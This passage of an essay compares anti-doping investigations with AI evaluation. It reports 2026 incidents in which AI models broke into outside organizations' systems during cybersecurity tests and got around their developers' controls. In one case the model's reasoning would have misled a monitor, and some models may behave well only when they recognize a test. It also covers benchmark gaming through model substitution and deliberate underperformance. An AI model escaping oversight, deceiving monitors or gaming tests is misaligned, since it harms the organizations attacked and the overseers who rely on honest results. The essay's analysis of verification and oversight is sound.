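Retaliation was the other obstacle. Armstrong and his circle attacked people who spoke against him, including Betsy Andreu, a teammate's wife, and Christophe Bassons, a French rider who had criticized doping. The Code did not make retaliation an offense until 2021, years after those attacks. Insiders also exposed Russia's state-run scheme, at considerable personal risk.

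### Why exposed schemes mislead

An investigator's report on a single doping scheme can explain how it worked in more detail than any survey could, including who bought the drugs and why a test didn't detect them. It can't establish how many similar schemes exist, because investigators can describe only the schemes that somebody exposed.

Those schemes are also likely to involve more people than the rest. Suppose each person who knows about a doping program has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. With *k* insiders, the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − 0.99^(*kt*). A team program with 30 insiders has a 95 percent chance of exposure within ten years, whereas an athlete who shares the secret with two people has about an 18 percent chance. If both kinds of scheme were equally common, about five in six of those exposed in that time would be team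 programs. A reader of the case reports might conclude that doping usually involves a large conspiracy, although only half the schemes in this invented example do.

USADA partly avoids the problem by counting every podium place in the Tour from 1999 to 2005. It links 20 of the 21 to likely doping, through admissions, sanctions, investigations or blood values over the federation's limit. That is strong evidence about the top three finishers, but it doesn't give a rate for the other riders, who may have finished lower partly because they were clean.

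### How the AI failures of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI models broke into real organizations' computer systems, or tried to, during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. These failures are relevant here because of how people discovered them.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July, after signs in May | The victim, then OpenAI on July 19–20 | Victim on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
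| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | Anthropic, on July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, in September |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | The institute, on July 28 | The institute, on August 4 |
| Meta | Not disclosed at first | Not disclosed at first | Meta, in early August |
| Google | May | Its outside tester, by late July | A newspaper, on September 18 |

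In the first case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced an intrusion into its systems without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant the agents' behavior was. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI notified Hugging Face ten days after the intrusion. As in the doping cases, some insiders had seen part of the problem before outsiders knew about it.

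OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

That search missed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explains that it found overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, so preparing for the review was useful before the review began. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

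The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because a setup error had connected the models to the internet and they appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors would have missed the worst case, because the model's written reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

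The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. A person outside the institute prevented the most serious outcome by refusing to accept malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause may be improved training, or the newer models may have recognized that they were being tested.

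*Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its incident on a setup error by Irregular, an outside testing company, and promised a full report. Irregular said it was the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed. The company had also run Google's test. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the incident in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) quotes a Google vice president's reason for not disclosing it, that "the model acted appropriately," since it reportedly stopped without taking any information. That may be a fair judgment of the model, but it is a weaker reason for Google to stay silent about a test in which its model broke into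 three companies.

OpenAI found its agents' activity after one of its own security alerts. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular reported to Google after that disclosure. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the incidents at Anthropic and Google might have stayed hidden for longer. No employee is publicly known to have exposed any of the incidents, although someone must have told the *Journal* about Google's.

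AI investigators can often count the tests in which nothing went wrong, which gives them an advantage over doping investigators. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 4 in 100,000. At the British institute, Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. The tasks, models and internet access differed too much for either figure to be a general rate of misbehavior, but both have a known denominator, which nobody has for doping programs like Festina's.

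### Duties to report and protection for those who do

California, New York and the European Union have written rules on AI incidents and on the people who report wrongdoing. New York's AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027; labor law already applies | Incident duty August 2, 2025; AI whistleblower protection August 2, 2026 |
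| Time to report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Whom the rules protect | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees and contractors, under general labor law | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |

California's law, SB 53, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the 2026 incidents probably fall outside this definition. OpenAI's comes closest, since its agents worked around the company's own controls. Reports go to the state's emergency services office and stay confidential, so even a reportable incident might not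 become public.

The same law forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But this special protection doesn't cover contractors, most other staff or anyone who goes straight to a newspaper. California's general labor law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities, so it is less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

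New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law but defines an incident in much the same way, so developers have to report little more. The act has no whistleblower section. The state's general labor law protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but an employee worried about a misleading safety claim might struggle to show such a danger.

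The European duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. How far the duty applies to models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, remains uncertain.

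Europe's whistleblower rules cover more people and, under certain conditions, protect those who go public. But they apply only to breaches of EU law and might be of little practical use to a researcher dismissed in San Francisco.

None of the three systems has an equivalent of sport's reduced bans. Protection from retaliation helps an employee who saw wrongdoing, but not necessarily one who took part in it, for example by helping to write a misleading system card. Armstrong's teammates could describe the doping program because they had doped too. Leniency for employees who took part in wrongdoing would be a reasonable addition, though this is an inference from sport.

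The incident rules also apply to developers but not to the evaluators they hire. When a doping laboratory makes an adverse finding, it notifies WADA as well as the organization that ordered the test. Irregular told Google, and Google decided it didn't need to tell the public. A similar rule for evaluators would have required Irregular to send the same report to a regulator.

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery, such as California's fifteen days, also do little about a developer that doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The three it disclosed first had also gone unnoticed in its records, some since April, and it found all three within a day of starting to search.

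## Investigations of swapped samples and altered records

Russian athletes had help from the laboratory that tested their samples, whereas Festina's riders and BALCO's sprinters had to get theirs past an honest one. Between 2011 and 2015, officials at Russia's sports ministry, its anti-doping agency, the Moscow laboratory and the security service (FSB) worked together to turn positive tests into negative ones.

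### From a television film to the McLaren reports

In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about organized doping in Russian athletics. Its main witnesses were Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner. WADA set up a three-person Independent Commission to investigate, and it reported on November 9, 2015. *The independent commission report #2* (McLaren, Pound and Younger, 2016) explains that the commission held some material back for two months to avoid interfering with a French investigation.

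The commission found that doping was systematic in Russian athletics and that security officers were inside the laboratory. It also found that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had ordered the destruction of 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived. He resigned and left for the United States. But the commission didn't learn what had happened to samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Rodchenkov described this to the *New York Times* in May 2016, and WADA asked Richard McLaren, a law professor who had sat on the commission, to check his account.

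McLaren had 57 days to produce his first report, *The independent person report* (McLaren, 2016), in which he concluded that the ministry had directed the scheme with the FSB's active help. In *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016), published in December 2016, he identified more than 1,000 athletes who appeared to have taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it. That figure is not a count of proven rule violations, which would need evidence against each athlete.

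### Positives that disappeared

McLaren calls the everyday method the "Disappearing Positive Methodology." The Moscow laboratory screened each sample in the normal way. If the screen showed a banned substance, the laboratory told a liaison official, and the ministry replied with either "quarantine," which left the athlete unprotected, or "save," which meant that the laboratory entered a negative result in ADAMS, WADA's worldwide database.

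The laboratory tested samples accurately because the ministry needed true results to know whom to protect. It falsified results only when reporting them in ADAMS, so the true values could remain in its own database. For one well-known female athlete, ADAMS showed a ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural steroid, of 1.3. McLaren's scientific adviser asked the laboratory's new director for the internal record, which showed a ratio of 6.7, strong evidence of doping.

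WADA made the method harder to use in 2014 by requiring laboratories to enter a steroid profile for every sample. The Moscow laboratory then had to invent profiles or leave them blank. After a national weightlifting championship that August, the laboratory sent the liaison official a list with eight "testosterone lovers" highlighted and asked for their steroid values from when they were clean. ADAMS has a test result for each of the eight but no steroid profile.

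A false entry in the records leaves the incriminating urine in the bottle, available for a later retest. Foreign scientists would also be working in the Sochi laboratory, so for the Games the organizers of the scheme decided to replace the urine itself.

### A hole in the wall at Sochi

Before the Games, selected athletes supplied several portions of their own urine from periods when they were clean. The Moscow laboratory checked the urine, and the FSB took it to freezers in a building next to the Sochi laboratory.

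Bottles reach a laboratory under a code number, so the conspirators had to find out which belonged to whom. Each protected athlete photographed the doping control form after giving a sample and sent the picture to an official. An FSB officer then slowly thawed that athlete's clean urine, because heating might degrade it. Rodchenkov's deputy added salt or water to match its density to the figure on the form.

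The rest had to wait until the last foreign staff had gone home. The employee in charge of storage carried the B bottles out of the secure store in his coat pocket. He passed them and the A bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. The FSB had learned to remove the caps without leaving damage visible to the naked eye. Rodchenkov and his helpers swapped the urine and passed the bottles back through the hole. Honest analysts could then test both bottles without finding any banned substances.

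The Moscow laboratory kept using the technique after the Games. An FSB team, whom the staff called the "magicians," came about once a month to open 5 to 20 bottles.

### What the bottles still showed

Rodchenkov had an obvious reason to say he was following orders, so McLaren looked for physical evidence that didn't depend on his testimony. An expert managed to unscrew the sample bottles' caps and found that doing so left microscopic scratches inside the caps. He then looked for similar marks on bottles from protected athletes.

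| Trace | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches inside the cap | Tools used to force the cap off | All 96 Olympic bottles examined; 18 of 21 Paralympic bottles |
| Salt level impossible in a healthy person | Salt or water added to match the form | 8 of 96 Olympic samples |
| Another person's DNA | Borrowed urine | None of 16 samples from the original list; 2 of 12 athletes targeted as late additions |

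Leaked sediment hid any marks on the other three Paralympic bottles.

DNA testing was nearly useless for exposing the swaps, because most of the substituted urine was the athlete's own. It worked only where the plan to use the athlete's own urine had failed. Rodchenkov remembered officials adding female ice hockey players to the protected list late, and he doubted that the freezers held enough of their clean urine. Two of the players' samples contained male DNA.

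Events in Moscow in December 2014 provided another check on Rodchenkov's account. WADA planned a surprise inspection, but its inspectors needed visas, so the ministry knew they were coming. Rodchenkov listed 37 samples that he knew were positive and had reported as negative. The magicians opened bottles on December 12, and the inspectors arrived five days later. They took away 26 of the listed samples, and 25 of those later proved to have tampering marks. Rodchenkov had said that the team didn't swap some of the samples on the list, including the one without marks.

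McLaren calls the forensic evidence conclusive. That seems right about the existence of the scheme, since the marks, the salt, the DNA and the emails all support it. A scratched cap is weaker evidence against an individual athlete, because it doesn't show what the athlete knew. Arbitrators later rejected many of the Sochi cases against individuals.

### The database that changed

WADA still wanted the Moscow laboratory's internal data, which could support cases against hundreds of athletes. In 2018 it made access to the data a condition of reinstating Russia's anti-doping agency, and its experts copied the database in Moscow in January 2019.

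WADA's investigators could check the Moscow laboratory's data because a whistleblower had already given WADA a copy dating from 2015. They found that hundreds of suspected positives were missing from the later version and that somebody had deleted or altered the underlying instrument files. Some of the changes dated from December 2018 and January 2019, after WADA had demanded the data. Whoever made them had set computer clocks back so that the files would look old. Somebody had also planted messages to suggest that Rodchenkov had invented positives to extort money from athletes.

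In December 2019 WADA declared the Russian agency noncompliant and imposed four years of sanctions on Russian sport. The agency disputed this, and the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. On December 17, 2020, the arbitrators accepted that the data had been manipulated but cut the sanctions to two years. They cited proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport, but said the shorter term didn't excuse what the authorities had done. Russians competed at the next Summer and Winter Games without their flag or anthem.

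### Llama 4 Maverick

Better drug detection would have helped very little at Sochi. If *s* is the chance that somebody swaps a doped athlete's sample and *p* is the chance that the laboratory finds the drug in an unswapped one, the chance of catching the athlete is (1 − *s*) × *p*. If *s* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.8, that chance is 4 percent, and a perfect laboratory would raise it only to 5 percent.

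An evaluator of AI models likewise depends on getting the right model. The athletes' samples were swapped for their own frozen urine, and by analogy the most likely substitute for a model is another version from the same developer. Evaluators can also test a different version without anyone intending to deceive them, since they often have to start before the final version exists, as METR did with Mythos 5.2.

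The best-known mismatch involved LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that this put Maverick in second place. But the version people could download was different. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

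LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, tightened its rules and added the released version. That version ranked 32nd, with a rating of about 1,270, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The submitted version's rating was nearly 150 points higher, which means that voters would prefer it in about 70 percent of direct contests between the two. The fall in rank exaggerates the difference a little, because many models have nearly equal ratings.

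Meta's announcement did include the word "experimental," and the ranking wasn't a safety claim. But *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as later saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A developer that did this with safety tests could publish scores that were each accurate, even though no single model had achieved them all.

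Anyone could download the released Maverick, so LMArena needed only days to settle the matter. With a closed model, outsiders can test the product but usually can't get the version the evaluator tested.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

Several research groups have tried to tell from the outside which model a service is running. They mostly worry that companies reselling access to other developers' models might substitute cheaper ones to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 models offered by unofficial resellers. Eleven failed an identity check based on their answers to probing questions, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Two services' versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 looked more like the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

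Closely related models are much harder to tell apart than unrelated ones. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98 percent on unrelated models. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because a provider can instruct it to give another name.

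A dishonest provider could also cheat only when it notices a test. Cai and colleagues describe a service that recognizes well-known benchmark questions and sends them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get the substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same concern about unusual-looking queries. An auditor should therefore use questions that resemble those of ordinary customers.

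Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this with a method that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it would find each answer from the service:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(expected variance)

Honest providers use different settings, which can make a whole batch of answers look odd. The auditor first corrects for this by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, until the average *z* is close to zero. An answer from another model may still stand out, so the auditor then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce, for example more than 7 in 200.

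Among 26 ordinary, presumably honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent, and most rates were far below 1 percent. The table gives the chance of detecting a service that advertises Qwen3.8-27B but secretly answers 10 percent of 200 requests with something else.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
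| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Two older methods detected nothing under comparable conditions with short answers. The audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing.

The bottom row matters most for safety claims, because a developer that misled an evaluator would probably use a model closely related to the released one. With long answers, the chance of detecting that substitute stayed at or below 7 percent even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. A developer that switched models completely after the test would be easier to catch than one that mixed them, but the auditor would still need the tested model's weights, which only the developer has for most frontier models.

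### A sealed bottle for a model

Developers could instead prove which model they are running, using as their basic tool a cryptographic hash, the fingerprint described earlier for stored models. A common type of hash is 64 characters long, far too short to reveal the model, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

If the Moscow laboratory had sent WADA a hash of its database every night, WADA could have shown in 2019 that somebody had changed the files, even without the whistleblower's copy. The hashes would not have let WADA recover the missing results or detect false entries that the laboratory made before sending that day's hash.

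A published hash proves little unless somebody also shows that the test used the matching file. For this, engineers use an enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there. The chip contains secret keys from the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for checking its signatures. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine the two tools in roughly this order:

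1. The developer fixes the model, the auditor fixes the questions and test code, and each can publish a hash.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a report containing hashes of the software it has loaded. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software they have agreed to trust.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
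4. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score. The record goes into a public log.
5. The released model also runs in an enclave, which hashes the model when it loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the record. Each customer can receive a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model.

The fifth step would have automatically exposed a case like Maverick's. It is also the most demanding step for developers, because they would have to serve all their customers from enclaves.

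Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain why the second step requires more than a signature. A hash shows that the enclave is running a specific program, but not what that program does. The source code must be open, and anyone who compiles it must get an identical file, so that outsiders can match the hash to code they have read. The check must also include a fresh random number, or a dishonest operator could replay an old report.

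Schnabl and colleagues built a working version with a small Llama model and 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. By their price figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per word as an ordinary AI chip, mainly because it had to use slower general-purpose processors. They expect suitable AI chips to cut the overhead to around five times. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5 percent for the computing itself.

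The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a compressed one. It scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model under somewhat different settings. Their system can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. Such a difference could be serious when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

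### Two pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave with the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, and both organizations then reviewed and approved the code. The enclave, on an Nvidia H100 chip, received the real files over encrypted connections, ran the test, gave the researcher the result and shut down.

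Even the real files were public stand-ins for secret ones. The model was GPT-2, an old model, and the test was five rows from a biology dataset. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that this approach "could be applied at scale today." That seems optimistic, given that the 2024 trial had five questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect either side's actual secrets.

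Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a second pilot in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions while Google kept the model's weights to itself. One set of questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. Because the enclave prevents the developer from recording the questions, evaluators could reuse them for years.

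Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the evaluator, a nonprofit called AVERI, agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the system software and get identical files. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the enclave's report, so the company under test supplied much of the equipment for checking it. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position. But an evaluator who wants protection against a dishonest developer, not just accidental leaks, should use another company's cloud and verification service.

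### What a signed record leaves open

The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's behavior. If it covers only the weights, a developer could test the model with a cautious system prompt and strict filters, then loosen both after release, and the hash would still match. Including the prompt and filters would prevent this, but developers adjust them often, and every harmless correction would break the match. One possible compromise, inferred from how enclaves work, is to hash each component separately. A customer could then see that the weights were unchanged but the biology filter was new.

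Model updates raise the same issue on a larger scale. A signed record for one version is not evidence about the next, which evaluators may not get to test. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute examine Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. A hash would at least stop anyone from presenting an older result as one for the new model.

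A developer could also run many tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tried 27 private variants on LMArena before publishing the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good, picking the highest rating would have inflated it by about two standard errors. Signing the published result would not solve this problem. The developer would have to register every test before running it, so that outsiders could count any results that were not published.

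Enclaves have security flaws of their own, and Schnabl and colleagues mention several published attacks. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions if a major state tried hard to break them. Sochi supports that concern, because a state security service there defeated a supposedly tamper-evident bottle. For most commercial models, the more likely adversary is a company, which has fewer resources than a state and more to lose from being caught.

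A genuine record can also describe a poor test. If the evaluator used weak prompts or too small a budget, or if the model deliberately underperformed, the enclave will still sign the misleading score. A later reviewer can, however, use the signed record to see exactly which questions and settings produced the result.

Enclaves suit automated tests best. In an exercise with human participants, like the one behind Anthropic's CB-2 judgment, an enclave could prove which model the participants used and what output they received, but not how skilled they were, what they looked up elsewhere or whether the graders were right.

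## Investigations of the bodies that control testing

A sealed bottle and an honest laboratory achieve little if the people who choose whom to test, and those who act on the results, don't want to catch anybody. In sport, the bodies that do this may also sell television rights, look for sponsors or depend on governments for money. Investigators have looked closely at three of them: the world federations for cycling and athletics, and WADA itself.

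### Armstrong's federation

In 2014 the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's world federation, set up an independent commission to examine the federation's own record on doping. The inquiry took 13 months and cost the UCI £3 million, according to road.cc. The UCI's president had recently defeated his predecessor in an election, so he had less to fear from the findings than earlier presidents did.

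The most serious allegation was that Lance Armstrong had paid the UCI to hide a positive test from the 2001 Tour de Suisse. *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015) found no evidence for it. Three of Armstrong's five samples from that race looked suspicious for EPO, but none was positive, and he didn't make the $25,000 donation in question until May 2002.

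The commission did find that the UCI had done Armstrong many favors. The UCI accepted a backdated prescription as an excuse for his 1999 positive test for cortisone. When he came out of retirement in 2009, the rules required him to spend a set period in the testing pool before he raced. Pat McQuaid, then the UCI's president, let him return 13 days early, against the advice of McQuaid's own staff. Later the same day, Armstrong told McQuaid that he would ride in the Tour of Ireland, a race run by people McQuaid knew. The commission had no direct evidence of a deal.

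The UCI also interfered with an earlier inquiry. In August 2005 the newspaper *L'Équipe* reported that Armstrong's samples from the 1999 Tour de France contained EPO, and the UCI hired a Dutch lawyer, Emile Vrijman, to investigate. It restricted him to procedural questions, against his suggestion, and told the public otherwise. The UCI and Armstrong's team then helped to draft the report, mainly to make sure it reflected their conclusions, and never publicly acknowledged this. Marty and colleagues concluded that the UCI "had no intention of pursuing an independent report."

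Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president until 2005, said the commission had vindicated him. Cyclingnews' *CIRC finds no proof of UCI corruption but questions linger over governance* quotes him as saying there was "no indication of corruption." Tygart, the head of USADA, thought the same findings confirmed that "greed, power, and profit" had motivated the UCI's leaders. Verbruggen was right about the alleged bribes. But the UCI had reasons other than bribes to protect Armstrong, because he was a famous American cancer survivor who could restore the sport's image after the Festina scandal. This is roughly how an organizer behaves in Buechel and colleagues' model when it fears a scandal more than doping.

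The commission described a president with few checks on his power and a policy of containing the doping problem, but it didn't accuse the leaders of knowingly letting dopers race. Until about 2006, the UCI announced its sample collections in advance and left riders unattended after notifying them.

### The list of 23

People paid to hide cases at the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF and now World Athletics. The biological passport was beginning to identify Russian athletes whom ordinary tests had missed. In November 2011 the federation's president, Lamine Diack, put his personal legal adviser, Habib Cissé, in charge of the Russian passport cases. According to McLaren and colleagues, Cissé soon obtained a list of 23 Russians with suspicious profiles and took the information to Moscow. He gave it to Valentin Balakhnichev, who was both president of Russia's athletics federation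 and treasurer of the IAAF.

One of the 23 was the marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova. A Russian national coach told her she could have her name removed for €150,000. The price later rose to €450,000, which she and her husband took to Moscow in cash on three trips in 2012. She ran at the London Olympics that summer. The IAAF's staff had prepared a formal notice of her case in June, but Cissé delivered it to the Russian federation by hand and it never reached her.

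The money only delayed her suspension. Experts had judged by December 2011 that she was likely doping, but the IAAF did not suspend her until April 2014, about 28 months later. Just before the suspension, a Singapore company called Black Tidings refunded €300,000 of her money.

The passport had worked, and several of the IAAF's staff tried to make the federation act on it. The federation's senior doctor refused to send Shobukhova's profile back to the experts for another opinion. In January 2013 its lawyer, Huw Roberts, asked Diack whether there was an agreement not to proceed with six delayed Russian cases, and Diack said there was. Roberts offered to resign but stayed when Diack assured him that the cases would go ahead. The cases stalled again, and Roberts left in 2014. The staff had no established way to report such a problem above their department, and Diack, the federation's president,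 was responsible for it.

Moscow was to host the 2013 world championships. According to press reports cited by McLaren and colleagues, Diack told French prosecutors that suspending the Russians beforehand would have been "a catastrophe" for television and marketing income. The federation blamed a few rogue individuals and said, correctly, that the athletes whose cases were delayed hadn't competed in Moscow. The commission thought knowledge of the problem extended well beyond those individuals. It cited an email from July 2013 in which the deputy secretary general, Nick Davies, suggested waiting until after the championships to name the guilty athletes. Davies said that he was only brainstorming, that nobody carried out the plan, and that he knew of no case the federation had wrongly held back.

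A Paris court convicted Diack of corruption in September 2020 and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended. DW's *Former IAAF head Diack convicted of corruption* (2020) reports that prosecutors accused him of soliciting more than €3 million from athletes. He died in 2021, before an appeal court ruled. The court also convicted his son Papa Massata Diack, a marketing consultant to the federation, who denied the charges. In November 2024 France's highest court ordered a new hearing of the son's case, according to Dawn's *Diack's son to face new trial* (2024).

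### A hotel kitchen in Shijiazhuang

In the third case, nobody has shown that an official took money or did a favor. From January 1 to 3, 2021, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, collected 60 urine samples at a national swimming meet in Shijiazhuang. A laboratory found trimetazidine, a heart drug banned in sport, in 28 of them, or 47 percent. Worldwide, less than 1 percent of samples test positive. The 28 samples came from 23 swimmers, according to WADA's account, which USADA reproduces with its own rebuttals.

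CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had swallowed the drug unknowingly in food from their hotel's kitchen, where investigators had found traces. It decided that nobody had broken a rule, so it did not suspend anyone or publish anything. By its own account, WADA reviewed the decision from June 15 to July 31, 2021, when it chose not to appeal (WADA, 2024). By then the Olympic pool events in Tokyo were nearly over, and some of the 23 had won medals. The public learned of the case in April 2024 from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

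WADA pointed out that the concentrations were very low and that the swimmers came from different regions but had stayed in the same hotel. Some swimmers gave several samples, and their results switched between positive and negative, which fits small accidental exposures better than a course of the drug. WADA couldn't send investigators to China during the pandemic, and its lawyers expected to lose an appeal.

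Critics reply that nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen, where Chinese state investigators found the traces more than two months after the meet. They also object to the procedure, because even an athlete who tests positive through contamination would normally face a provisional suspension, disqualification from the event and public disclosure. USADA adds that swimmers who lost to the 23 at the meet never received their rightful places.

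The test results strongly suggest that the swimmers got the drug from a shared source. That source could have been contaminated food or a doctor who gave the whole group the same small dose, although the doctor is less likely because the swimmers came from different regions. Evidence of how the drug reached the kitchen might show which explanation is right, but no outside investigator collected any at the time.

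WADA hired Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. It asked him whether there was any sign of bias toward China or other impropriety, and whether the decision not to appeal was reasonable (WADA, *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine*, 2024). In his *Investigation report* (2024), Cottier found no bias and considered the decision reasonable. But he found that CHINADA had not followed the required procedures, and he called WADA's silence about this "curious" (ABC News, *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*). WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, welcomed the findings and said there were lessons to learn.

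Neither question covered whether the swimmers had doped. *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report* (Tygart) calls for a new investigation in which neutral third parties choose both the investigator and the scope. This request seems fair because WADA had chosen the questions for an inquiry into itself, as the UCI had done with Vrijman, although WADA was open about what they were.

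*US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (张, 2026) reports that USADA, the American agency, accepted a tribunal's finding that contaminated oxtail had caused the sprinter Erriyon Knighton's positive test. WADA and World Athletics each appealed, and he received a four-year ban. WADA can cite the case as proof that it challenges weak contamination claims. Its critics can reply that it was more skeptical of the American's meal than of the Chinese kitchen. The evidence in the two cases was different, so the comparison alone supports neither conclusion.

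### Testers at arm's length

World Athletics responded to the Diack scandal in 2017 by creating the Athletics Integrity Unit, which has its own board and decides doping cases without the president's involvement. World Athletics still funds the unit, but the unit does challenge national bodies. Its *Appeal Decisions* lists a February 2026 case in which the unit partly won an appeal against Ethiopia's anti-doping agency and the runner Diribe Welteji, who received a two-year ban for an offense involving sample collection.

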